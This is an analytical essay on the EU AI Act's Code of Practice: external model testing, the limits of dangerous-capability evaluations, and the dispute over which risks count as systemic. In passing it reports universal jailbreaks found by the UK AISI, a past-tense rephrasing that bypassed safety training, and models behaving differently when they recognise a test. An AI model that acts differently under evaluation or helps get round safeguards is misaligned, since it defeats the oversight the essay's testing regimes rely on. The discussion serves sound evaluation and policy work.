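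Outside tests may well be weaker than a company's own, since outsiders usually know the model less well, have less time with it and see less of its internals. But the companies also asked for limits on outsiders' access. Microsoft wanted the chairs to replace their emphasis on white-box or grey-box access and on dedicated data and computing resources with a "more flexible approach". The joint paper asked that outsiders get API access only. There are real security reasons for such limits, since every additional person with deep access is another route by which a model could leak. Still, a company can't fairly treat the weakness of outside tests as a fixed fact while asking for restrictions that help keep them weak.

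Microsoft's own proposal also depended on measurement. Under it, the Code would encourage outside assessment only when a model "poses additional risks compared to existing" models with systemic risk, and the provider would test the model to find that out. If tests are too immature for a mandate, they are also a poor basis for deciding that a model doesn't need outside scrutiny. Google's 2023 paper had the same problem.

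#### Does poor measurement favour fewer outside tests?

A simple model helps here. Let *p* be the chance that a provider's own tests find a dangerous capability the model really has, and let *q* be the chance that outside tests find it. If the two sets of tests fail independently of each other, adding the outside tests raises the chance of detection by:

gain = (1 − p) × q

Outside testing raises the chance of finding a capability by the chance that the provider misses it multiplied by the chance that the outsiders then catch it. If both are equally likely to find it, with probability p, the gain is p(1 − p). A second set of tests adds about 5 percentage points when each set finds the capability 95% of the time, 25 points (the maximum) when each finds it half the time, and 9 points when each finds it 10% of the time.

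A second opinion is most valuable when tests are mediocre, and less valuable when they are nearly perfect or nearly useless. Microsoft's inference holds only if they are nearly useless. Calling evaluation science "nascent" doesn't establish that, since a young method can be far from reliable and still catch a good share of problems.

The model leaves out some factors that favour Microsoft. If outsiders run the same public benchmarks as the provider, they will tend to miss the same capabilities, and the gain shrinks towards zero. Outside tests can also raise false alarms. If supporting outsiders takes engineers away from internal testing, *p* falls. A duty that produced only duplicate benchmark runs would be a bad one. But these are reasons to require outside tests with different methods and adequate access, more than reasons to do without them.

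Immature science also makes independent testing more valuable as a guard against bias. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement for the think tank interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) pointed out that testers have a lot of discretion over how they evaluate these models. A tester decides which prompts to try, which tools to give the model and when to stop. In a mature field, a regulator could compare those choices with an accepted procedure. Without one, the regulator has to rely more on the judgement of whoever ran the test, and a provider has a commercial interest in finding that its model is safe to release.

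Soder and Oueslati accepted that the field of outside evaluators was young but, unlike Microsoft, wanted the Code to require outside assessment by default. A provider would be exempt only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. They argued that a mandate would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they needed to enter the market, whereas a voluntary system might leave the shortage in place. They cited the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly external audits of very large online platforms even though the organisations able to do them were also new. That precedent shows the EU has been willing to require audits before the capacity to do them was established, but it doesn't address Microsoft's likely concern about whether the resulting audits were any good.

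#### The phrase "state of the art"

Article 55 ties evaluation to the state of the art, which already adjusts the duty to the science to some extent. On a sensible reading, a provider doesn't have to run a test that nobody knows how to build. The duty becomes more demanding as methods improve, so legislators don't need to wait until the science is finished.

This answers only part of Microsoft's complaint. The phrase covers how providers test but not who does the testing, so it doesn't help if qualified outsiders don't exist. It is also hard to apply in a young field. The final safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Two competent teams could disagree about where that forefront is, and a provider might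 not learn that it had guessed wrong until the AI Office told it. Microsoft's worry about legal uncertainty therefore has some basis, though it applies to internal tests too.

The chairs largely agreed with Microsoft that the science was immature, but they treated this as a reason for providers to do more before releasing a model. In the third draft they described the state of the art in systemic risk assessment as "under-developed", and therefore wanted providers to look beyond known capabilities and carry out exploratory research and open-ended red-teaming. A recital in the final chapter also gives the precautionary principle particular importance where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". Microsoft's proposal, by contrast, would have let a provider release a model without outside tests while the science developed.

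### The best case for the companies

The companies' position is stronger if one drops the general claim about science and looks at practical costs.

Skilled staff are the most obvious of these. Outside testing takes up people on both sides, because the provider's engineers have to set up access, fix bugs and check whether a low score reflects a real limit or a broken test. The drafts themselves recognised this, and the final chapter requires adequate engineering support for evaluation teams. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A rough calculation shows the scale. If 15 providers, the top of the drafters' estimate for the upper tier, each released two new models a year, and outsiders spent 20 working days on each of the four risks that the final Code specifies, the work would come to:

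15 × 2 × 4 × 20 = 2,400 team-days a year

That is about 11 teams working full-time, which is feasible for an industry of this size. But the teams aren't interchangeable, because people who can judge how much a model helps with pathogens usually can't judge how well it breaks into networks. Companies also tend to want them at short notice around a release. Scarcity is therefore a good argument for an exception when no suitable team is available, but a weaker one for removing the duty even when one is.

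False assurance may be the more serious problem. Customers and officials are likely to trust a clean result from an independent body more than the same result from the company selling the model. If the independent test was shallow, that extra trust is misplaced, and the model may reach the market with less caution than if everyone had known that no outsider had examined it. Microsoft hinted at this when it said that criteria for the validity of external tests were unfinished. The danger is real, but it depends on how evaluators report their results, and requiring them to state what they tested, with what access and for how long could reduce it. The joint paper asked that assessors be unable to publish their findings, which would have made it harder for outsiders to check those details.

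Microsoft also warned against setting norms too early. The third draft listed qualifications for evaluation teams, including a relevant PhD, peer-reviewed publications or three years of applied experience. Microsoft objected that nobody had shown that these predicted good evaluation work. If a code endorses one type of CV early on, companies hire to match it and leave out people with unusual backgrounds, who may be the best at breaking a model. This is Microsoft's most persuasive point about immaturity, because it is specific and such a norm is difficult to undo. But it is an objection to the list of qualifications, not to the duty to use outside evaluators.

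It is also somewhat inconsistent with the rest of Microsoft's proposal, which would have encouraged outside assessment only if the provider could find "qualified external assessors". Without criteria, the provider would decide who counted as qualified. In February, the joint paper instead asked for fairly demanding conditions on evaluators, including demonstrated expertise, robust security and "genuine impartiality and objectivity".

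### How the clause changed from draft to draft

The first draft, from November 2024, was the broadest. Under it, providers would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deploying any model with systemic risk, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The draft named the AI Office as a possible tester. The article also raised the objections that companies later made, that the Act did not provide for such testing and that it was unclear who had the expertise to do it.

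The chairs rewrote the clause twice and then edited it again for the final text.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main exemption | Provider shows no additional risk and has the expertise itself | Model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one or "safely derived" | Model is "similarly safe or safer" |
| What outsiders do | Relevant parts of the risk assessment | Risk assessment, including model evaluations | Model evaluations |
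| Search for an assessor | Good-faith effort | Best efforts, e.g. a public call of two weeks | Early search, e.g. a public call of 20 business days |
| If the search fails | Rely on internal tests and explain why | Count the gap as possible extra risk and uncertainty | Count the gap as possible extra uncertainty |
| Separate start date | None | 2 November 2025 | None |

The chairs made their biggest concession early. After the first draft, some participants wanted stricter rules on outside testing and others wanted it to be voluntary. The chairs said they had listed the specific cases in which outside assessment was appropriate partly to address providers' concerns, including the young ecosystem and the fear of a "de facto pre-approval regime". They added that providers did not have to follow an assessor's recommendations.

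In the third draft, the chairs gave providers until November 2025 to find an assessor, three months after the duties were due to begin. They said they did this because stakeholders considered the evaluator ecosystem too immature. The extension was a little odd as a response, since the company papers had asked for the measure to be voluntary. It didn't satisfy Microsoft, whose April paper came after the chairs had offered it. Three months would not have advanced the science much, though it might have given providers enough time to sign a contract with an evaluator.

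The same draft made two other concessions. Providers could turn down an evaluator who refused to protect confidential information, even if that left them without an outside evaluator. For testing after release, the chairs replaced "non-restrictive access" with access through an API, much as the joint paper had proposed.

Other critics thought the chairs had conceded too much. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the Centre for European Policy (a different think tank from CEPS, the Commission's contractor), Küsters said the draft had "severely restricted" external audits. He expected this to favour dominant companies, which can more easily audit themselves. The duty to use outside assessors was weaker than in the first draft, but it is less clear whether it weakened between the second and third. The chairs removed the condition about in-house expertise, so a provider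 with little expertise no longer needed outside assessors if its model was similar to an existing one. But a provider that failed to find an assessor now had to treat the lack of one as a risk, whereas before it only had to explain it.

The final text dropped the November date. It also extended the example of a public search from two weeks to 20 business days, the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati had proposed, though that could be a coincidence. The chairs did not adopt the rest of the proposal, which would have made a failed search the only exemption from outside testing.

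### Microsoft's conditions and the final exceptions

In its April paper, Microsoft said the Code should encourage outside assessment before release only if three conditions were all met. The final Code treats each condition differently.

| | Microsoft's proposal, April 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the clause | Encouraged | Required, unless an exception applies |
| Additional risk | Model must pose more risk than existing ones | Exempt if the provider can show it is similarly safe or safer |
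| In-house expertise | Provider must lack it | Makes no difference |
| Availability | Provider must be able to find qualified assessors | Exempt if it fails to appoint any after an early search |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Optional until standards exist | Expertise required, with "indicative" examples |
| Access | Flexible, including bug bounties and input to internal tests | Adequate for the test, including internal details where appropriate |

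Two of Microsoft's three conditions therefore have counterparts in the final exceptions, but both ideas were already in the second draft in December 2024, four months before Microsoft's paper. The chairs said they had written that draft partly in response to providers' comments, so if companies won these exceptions, they did so in the first round of comments.

The exceptions are also narrower than they look in the table. To count as similarly safe for a given risk, a model has to pass a comparison with a "safe reference model". The provider must not foresee the risk arising in any materially different way. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must have no known difference in architecture, capabilities or safeguards that could reasonably be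 expected to make it materially more dangerous. The provider has to allow a safety margin for measurement error. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. Microsoft's version contained none of these requirements and did not specify who had to prove what.

This exception should rarely be available for a new flagship model, because companies release flagship models to beat the scores of the previous ones. It is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions. The chairs were generous in letting any model released before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025 serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The third draft had set that cut-off at 2 May. The provider also needs good visibility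 into the reference model, so in practice it will mostly have to use one of its own.

This exception relies on benchmark scores, usually the provider's own. A benchmark that misses a dangerous capability could exempt a model from the outside tests that might have found it. If evaluation science is immature, that is a reason to keep the exception narrow.

The exception for a failed search is easier to abuse. In the third draft it covered providers that "fail to identify" a qualified assessor, and in the final Code it covers those that "fail to appoint" one. The new wording seems to include a provider that finds a suitable evaluator but can't agree on terms. The provider then has to take the missing test into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it makes that decision itself. How easily providers can abuse the exception depends largely on whether the AI Office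 asks for evidence of the search.

The final rules on resources for evaluators crossed the joint paper's red line on access. They drop the terms "grey-box" and "white-box" but still provide, where appropriate, for access to a model's activations and gradients and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers must weigh the security risks of giving such access. Microsoft had more success on qualifications. The rules still mention a PhD, but only as an example, alongside equivalent experience. If a field is "nascent", the chairs accept transferable experience in place of three years on the job.

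The chairs rejected only one condition outright, the one about in-house expertise. The final Code requires outside evaluations "in addition to internal model evaluations", however good the provider's own team is. If the chairs had accepted the condition, Microsoft, Google and the other large developers could have truthfully said that they had the experts and needed nobody else. The condition is unrelated to the maturity of the science, because a company's expertise does not show whether its tests are valid or whether it will report the results candidly.

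## What model evaluations could and could not show in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft objected to mandatory outside testing partly because, it said, the science of evaluation was new and few outsiders could do the work. Both claims were mostly true in April 2025. How strongly they support the objection depends on what tests could establish at the time. Those tests were much better at finding dangers than at ruling them out.

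### How a dangerous-capability test works

An evaluation of this kind starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse a model and where they would need its help. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives an example. The company was concerned about people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, who want to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Experts told Anthropic that such projects require a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and tend to have one or more bottlenecks. A model would therefore help most by assisting someone repeatedly over a long period. A test that asks for the formula of sarin measures very little, because anyone can look up the formula.

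Next, the tester needs tasks that stand in for the threat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes its methods in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The simplest tasks are open-ended questions, more than 280 each for biology and chemistry. In longer tasks, the model writes a laboratory protocol, and an automated grader scores it from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. AISI tried some of the protocols in a real laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful.

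The most direct method is an uplift study, in which one group can use a model and another has only the internet. In one study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about 54% of the group with the model did.

The tester also has to draw out the model's full ability. AISI's engineers spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model itself. A low score may therefore reflect how hard the tester tried, and an attacker with more time might do better.

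Scores are also hard to interpret without a human baseline. People with PhDs or similar experience got 38% on AISI's biology questions, so a model that scores 50% is well ahead of them, even though 50% sounds mediocre. By 2025 the best models beat that baseline by about 60%, which means they scored roughly 61%.

Someone has to decide which result triggers which action. Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could "significantly assist" the people in its threat model. Better measurement would help apply such a threshold, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable, which companies mostly decided for themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, noted that there was no established way to check these decisions before a release.

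### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a tester asks a model for dangerous help 300 times and it refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate is *r*, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − r)^300. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − r)^300 = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A model that never fails in 300 trials could still have a failure rate as high as about 1%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

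The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester used 30 different prompts ten times each, and the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, there are only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 9.5%. AISI runs most of its tasks ten times per model, but it avoids this mistake by calculating its margins of error from the number of tasks.

Running more trials doesn't show how a model behaves in situations the tester never thought of. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A tester who wrote every prompt in the present tense would miss that weakness, however many trials they ran. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

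*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A model that completes a dangerous task has the capability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks it or that the tester prompted the model poorly.

The Code's requirement to bring in outside evaluators depends mainly on tests finding problems, which they can do. Its exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, however, depends on tests showing that a problem is absent.

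### How good the tests were

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published three months before Microsoft's paper, contained most of the evidence Microsoft needed. This first edition, by 96 experts, described existing evaluations as mainly "spot checks" of behaviour in particular situations, which often missed hazards and could overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities. It called risk assessment "nascent", the word Microsoft later used, and found no fully validated, systematic way to estimate how likely or severe the harms were. It also said that current methods could be greatly improved. It recommended no policy, so both sides could quote it. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the review, also helped write the Code's safety chapter, so he evidently did not think that immature methods ruled out a duty to test.

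In the second edition, a year later, Bengio and colleagues described research on measuring capabilities and real-world effects as still "immature and fragmented", and wrote that reliable testing before release had become harder. Their main concern was an "evaluation gap" between test results and what happens in use. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standardised benchmark tests as more reliable versions.

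#### Benchmarks

The most detailed evidence on benchmarks comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether benchmarks measure what their creators claim, a property called construct validity. The researchers narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark, filtering by keyword, with an AI model and by hand. Then 29 experts answered 21 questions about each paper.

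About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, particularly for safety-related qualities such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

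These numbers support Microsoft, with some qualifications. Most of the benchmarks tested ordinary abilities such as reasoning or programming, and the sample ends in 2024. AISI's biology tests, with expert baselines and laboratory checks, are much more careful than the typical paper in the review. On 46 papers that two reviewers coded separately, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some of the faults are also easy to fix. The absence of margins of error in 84% of papers reflects habits in the field more than technical limits, and a regulator could simply require them.

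*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test format, for example whether the model picks from multiple-choice answers or writes its own. This could distort the comparison with a reference model that a provider can use to skip outside tests. Testing both models in the same format removes some of the error but not all of it, because models differ greatly in how sensitive they are to format.

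#### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests how well models work on their own, uses a more ambitious measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on most of its software tasks, of which it has more than a hundred. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from the time a human needs. In simplified form:

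chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a human takes, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's "time horizon", the value of *t* at which its chance of success is 50%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% reliability because measuring it would take many more tasks.

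The method has held up reasonably well. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new figures mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR had originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, and at that pace a 20% error amounts to a little over two months of progress.

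A bigger problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. On 8 May 2026 it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. That limit is seven times GPT-5's horizon from nine months earlier. Longer tasks are expensive to create because they require paying experts to spend days on each one, and the models keep improving in the meantime.

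#### AISI's results

AISI had tested more than 30 models by late 2025. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, meant for someone with one to three years' experience. Two years later the best models completed 50% on average, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete any expert-level task.

AISI's clearest findings concern safeguards. Its testers found "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system they tested. For two models released six months apart, finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes in one case and more than seven hours in the other. Such results don't depend on a theory of valid measurement, because testers can see directly whether they got the forbidden answers. The company can then work on the weakness.

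AISI did this work with API access, the level of access that the joint industry paper called for outside testers to have. This supports the companies' position, because API access was evidently enough to find serious flaws. It was less adequate for estimating how dangerous a model could be. AISI says it may underestimate models' capabilities, partly because it often can't fine-tune them (train them further on a specific task). An attacker who stole a model's weights could fine-tune it.

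### How companies used the same tests

AI companies were using evaluations to decide how to release their models. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable, and often match specific safeguards to specific capabilities. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

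In May 2025, a month after Microsoft's paper, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 even though its tests were inconclusive. Anthropic explained in its announcement that its rules require these protections if a model reaches a danger threshold, or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 reached the threshold for weapons assistance. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers told the company that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

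Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with the stricter protections, which included additional AI models that screen conversations for help with biological weapons and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. The tests could tell models apart, since Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested at the same time, did not come close to the threshold.

Anthropic, like the Code's chairs, treated weak evidence as a reason for more caution. Under its rule, if tests are too poor to clear any model, every new model gets the stricter protections even if it doesn't need them, and the screening blocks some legitimate scientific questions. But the company can apply the rule with today's tests, and the rule gives it a reason to improve them, because a better test might show that it can relax the protections.

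This example doesn't show that any company was inconsistent, because there is no evidence that Anthropic made Microsoft's argument. Anthropic was also acting under a policy that it could rewrite. It did so on 14 May 2025, in what it called a minor revision, so that the stricter security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. A legal duty is less flexible, and a company might reasonably want better tests before it risks a fine. However, the Code required providers to have outsiders run tests and to take the results into account, so an inconclusive result would not in itself have put a provider in breach.

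### Counting the outside assessors

Companies don't always name the outsiders who test their models. Anthropic's report on Opus 4, for example, mentions "external red-teaming partners" without identifying them. Any count of outside testers based on public documents is therefore a minimum.

| Body | Documented work in 2025 and 2026 | Tested models? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, biology, chemistry, autonomy and safeguards; more than 30 models since late 2023 | Yes |
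| METR | Autonomous software work; at least 15 models in 2025 | Yes |
| Gray Swan AI | Research with AISI on attacks against AI agents | Yes, for safeguards |
| SecureBio and Deloitte | Advised Anthropic on biological threats | Not in this role |

The US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. The US institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is responsible for testing advanced models for national-security risks, according to Soder and Prović.

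On this evidence, only two organisations, one of them part of a government, clearly tested many companies' models for dangerous capabilities in 2025 and 2026. The real number is higher, but Microsoft was right that there were few such organisations.

Even a few assessors can test a fair number of models. METR alone measured at least 15 in 2025, half of the 30 that 15 providers would release in a year at two models each. But it covered only one type of capability, and some of the models were freely available Chinese ones that it could test without the developer's cooperation. Biology and cyber tests need other specialists.

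METR still had limited capacity to evaluate models in 2026. Its evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, and it says it can't promise to cover every notable release. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, all from leading developers, among the recent models for which it had no time horizon.

The companies caused some of the shortage. In January 2025 Bengio wrote that outside audits needed more expertise, resources and access than were available, and that developers typically had little incentive to grant access. That spring, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that independent evaluators mainly tested finished models through an API, with the safeguards already in place. If such a model refuses to help with a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do if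 someone got past them. A rule on access could solve this, but training more biologists to evaluate models wouldn't.

Money was probably not the main obstacle. In its response to the third draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the systemic-risk rules would cover about 25 models. It estimated that testing, monitoring and transparency would cost a small fraction of what companies spend on computing power to train such a model. Companies that train these models can therefore afford evaluators, but may have trouble finding them.

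Outside testers may also find things that a company's own staff miss. Bengio and colleagues report that the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, depend on who is in the team, what instructions they get and how many attempts they make. This makes the method hard to standardise, but it also means that a second team is less likely to repeat the first team's mistakes.

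### Which claims were true, and when

Microsoft's description of the science as "nascent" was accurate in April 2025 and remained fair in 2026. The field developed in that time. METR, for instance, moved its testing to Inspect, a free software framework that AISI developed and many others use, which makes it easier for different organisations to run the same tests. But the models developed faster, which led to METR's 16-hour limit. Anyone who decided in 2025 to wait for mature tests would still have been waiting in 2026, with more capable models on the market.

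The claim that there were no settled criteria for a valid external test was also true, though here the situation has changed a little more. Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for designing benchmarks, including how to define an ability and choose representative tasks, and an evaluator could follow most of it today. There is still no agreed way to show that a model is safe enough, and the 2026 safety report gives little reason to expect one soon.

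Assessors were scarce in 2025 and 2026, especially for tests that need deep access or specialist knowledge. The Code makes an exception for providers that search for an assessor and fail to find one.

Microsoft's weakest claim was that mandatory outside testing would have no clear regulatory value. In April 2025 there was little public evidence either way, because outside evaluators had published few results that visibly changed a company's decision. Within a month, outside testers had contributed to Anthropic's decision to tighten its safeguards. By the end of the year, AISI had reported finding a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, including those that developers had specifically tried to protect.

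## The dispute over which risks count as systemic

The AI Act defines systemic risk only in general terms, so the chairs drew up a list of risks that providers should test for. Companies, a professional society, campaign groups and members of the European Parliament tried to change the list.

### What a place on the list means

The final Code names four risks that signatories must treat as systemic for every model in the Act's upper tier. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to work out how each risk could arise, run evaluations, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and keep monitoring after release. They must also define measurable risk "tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require.

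For any risk other than the four named in the Code, the provider first decides whether the risk is systemic. It lists candidates and checks them against the Code's criteria, one of which is that the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. If a risk meets the criteria, the provider must assess it almost as thoroughly as the four named ones, though it may use something other than tiers. If not, the provider need not assess it further. The main effect of naming a risk in the Code is therefore that the chairs, rather than the company, decide whether it is systemic.

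Testing for each listed risk also costs money. If an outside team needs 20 working days to test a model for one risk, and 30 new models come out each year, adding a fifth risk to the list would require 600 more team-days of testing a year.

The list could also matter to companies that don't sign the code. In a note in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office said that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, and that the list might ultimately belong in the Office's own guidelines.

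The chairs started with six risks in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and ended with four.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
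| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Harmful manipulation | Listed as "persuasion and manipulation" | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | Listed | Unlisted, assessed only under conditions | Unlisted, but an example providers must draw on |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |

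As the list got shorter, the duty to consider risks outside it became stricter. The first draft stated that providers "may identify" further risks. The third required them to select any other risk that was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The final Code requires them to compile a list of candidate risks from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights.

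### Three kinds of objection

Most of the people who wanted a risk off the list gave one or more of these reasons:

- The risk is speculative, because there is little evidence that it could happen.
- The risk is real, but nobody can measure it in a model alone, because it depends on the product built around the model.
- The risk is the responsibility of whoever builds or deploys the product, and other rules already cover it.

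Calling a risk speculative or unmeasurable is a form of the argument from immature science. The claim about responsibility concerns how the law divides work between companies, so it does not depend on how good the tests are.

### Discrimination and fundamental rights

The second draft described this risk as tendencies in a model's behaviour ("model propensities") that cause large-scale illegal discrimination. One example was the use of models in high-stakes automated decisions about many people. Another was a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to the many products built on it. The chairs excluded deliberate misuse.

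Google and Microsoft both asked for discrimination to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that the two companies' papers made this request in identical wording. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination off the list of mandatory risks.

The companies evidently coordinated, but that doesn't show that they caused the change, since the chairs had already raised the idea. The chairs also had an independent reason for it, because the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and a tendency to discriminate is not obviously a capability. They seem to have believed in this narrow reading. In their statement on the final text, they urged the European Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The companies may have helped to settle the question, but the chairs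 probably already favoured the change.

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs said the risks they had removed were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection law (GDPR), and its laws on online platforms (the Digital Services Act) and dominant digital companies (the Digital Markets Act). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of their reasoning matches the objection about responsibility, that developers can't know every use of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products on it should answer for violations of rights. Google and Microsoft got what they wanted on discrimination, but the chairs did not justify this by saying the science was immature.

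#### The reply from civil society

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, examined those other laws one by one in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). A product built on one of the most powerful models may not count as a high-risk AI system, in which case most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights don't apply to it. If it does count, its provider has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by supplying technical information. That duty may not cover bias in the underlying model.

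The other laws also had gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeepers" and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Regulators decide case by case whether data protection law applies to a given model.

CDT also pointed out that the draft did not oblige model providers to tell downstream companies how they had looked for bias. A recruitment firm might build a tool on someone else's model and find that the tool marks down certain applicants. The firm can adjust its tool, but it usually can't retrain the model, and it may not know what the developer has already checked. If the firm is to be responsible, it needs that information.

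These are real gaps, but a gap in other laws doesn't make a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. On that point, CDT cited research showing that larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. At least one form of bias can therefore grow with scale, so more capable models won't necessarily be fairer. Whether this makes the risk specific to high-impact capabilities depends on what "specific" means. The final Code treats such specificity as essential, and lists growth with capability only as a contributing characteristic.

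A very strict reading would also call the rest of the list into question, because less advanced models can write propaganda or help with a simple cyberattack too. The chairs partly addressed this by defining the listed risks by their scale and sophistication, and they could have tried the same with discrimination.

Civil society participants challenged the division of responsibility more directly in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), which CDT (2025) also published. They argued that the Act requires model providers to assess every systemic risk, whatever duties it places on others. They added that risks to fundamental rights arise partly from how a provider trains and fine-tunes its model, which downstream companies don't control.

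#### The parliamentarians' letter

In March 2025 some of the Act's negotiators wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories were seven members of the European Parliament who had all led work on the Act for the Parliament or their political groups. Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight current and former members.

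The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", and said "this was never the intention". It said that using a code of practice to narrow what legislators had agreed was "dangerous, undemocratic". It also asked what would happen if the providers of the most powerful models adopted more extreme political positions or facilitated election manipulation.

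The third draft required providers to select other risks that met its conditions, so "entirely voluntary" was an overstatement. But each provider would judge for itself whether the conditions held, which made the difference smaller in practice. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 made the same point when she asked, "But what is foreseeable?"

The letter's claim about democracy was better supported. The first two drafts had listed manipulation as a risk and mentioned election interference in its description. In the third draft, the chairs removed elections from that description and put "risk to democratic processes" among the risks outside the list.

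The negotiators' memory of what they intended is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle what the law means. The Act's definition mentions fundamental rights, which supports the letter, but it also refers to high-impact capabilities, which supports the chairs. The Act's reporting requirement favours the negotiators because, as CDT noted, the "serious incidents" that providers must report include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Under the third draft, a provider might therefore have had to report a harm it had never been obliged to look for.

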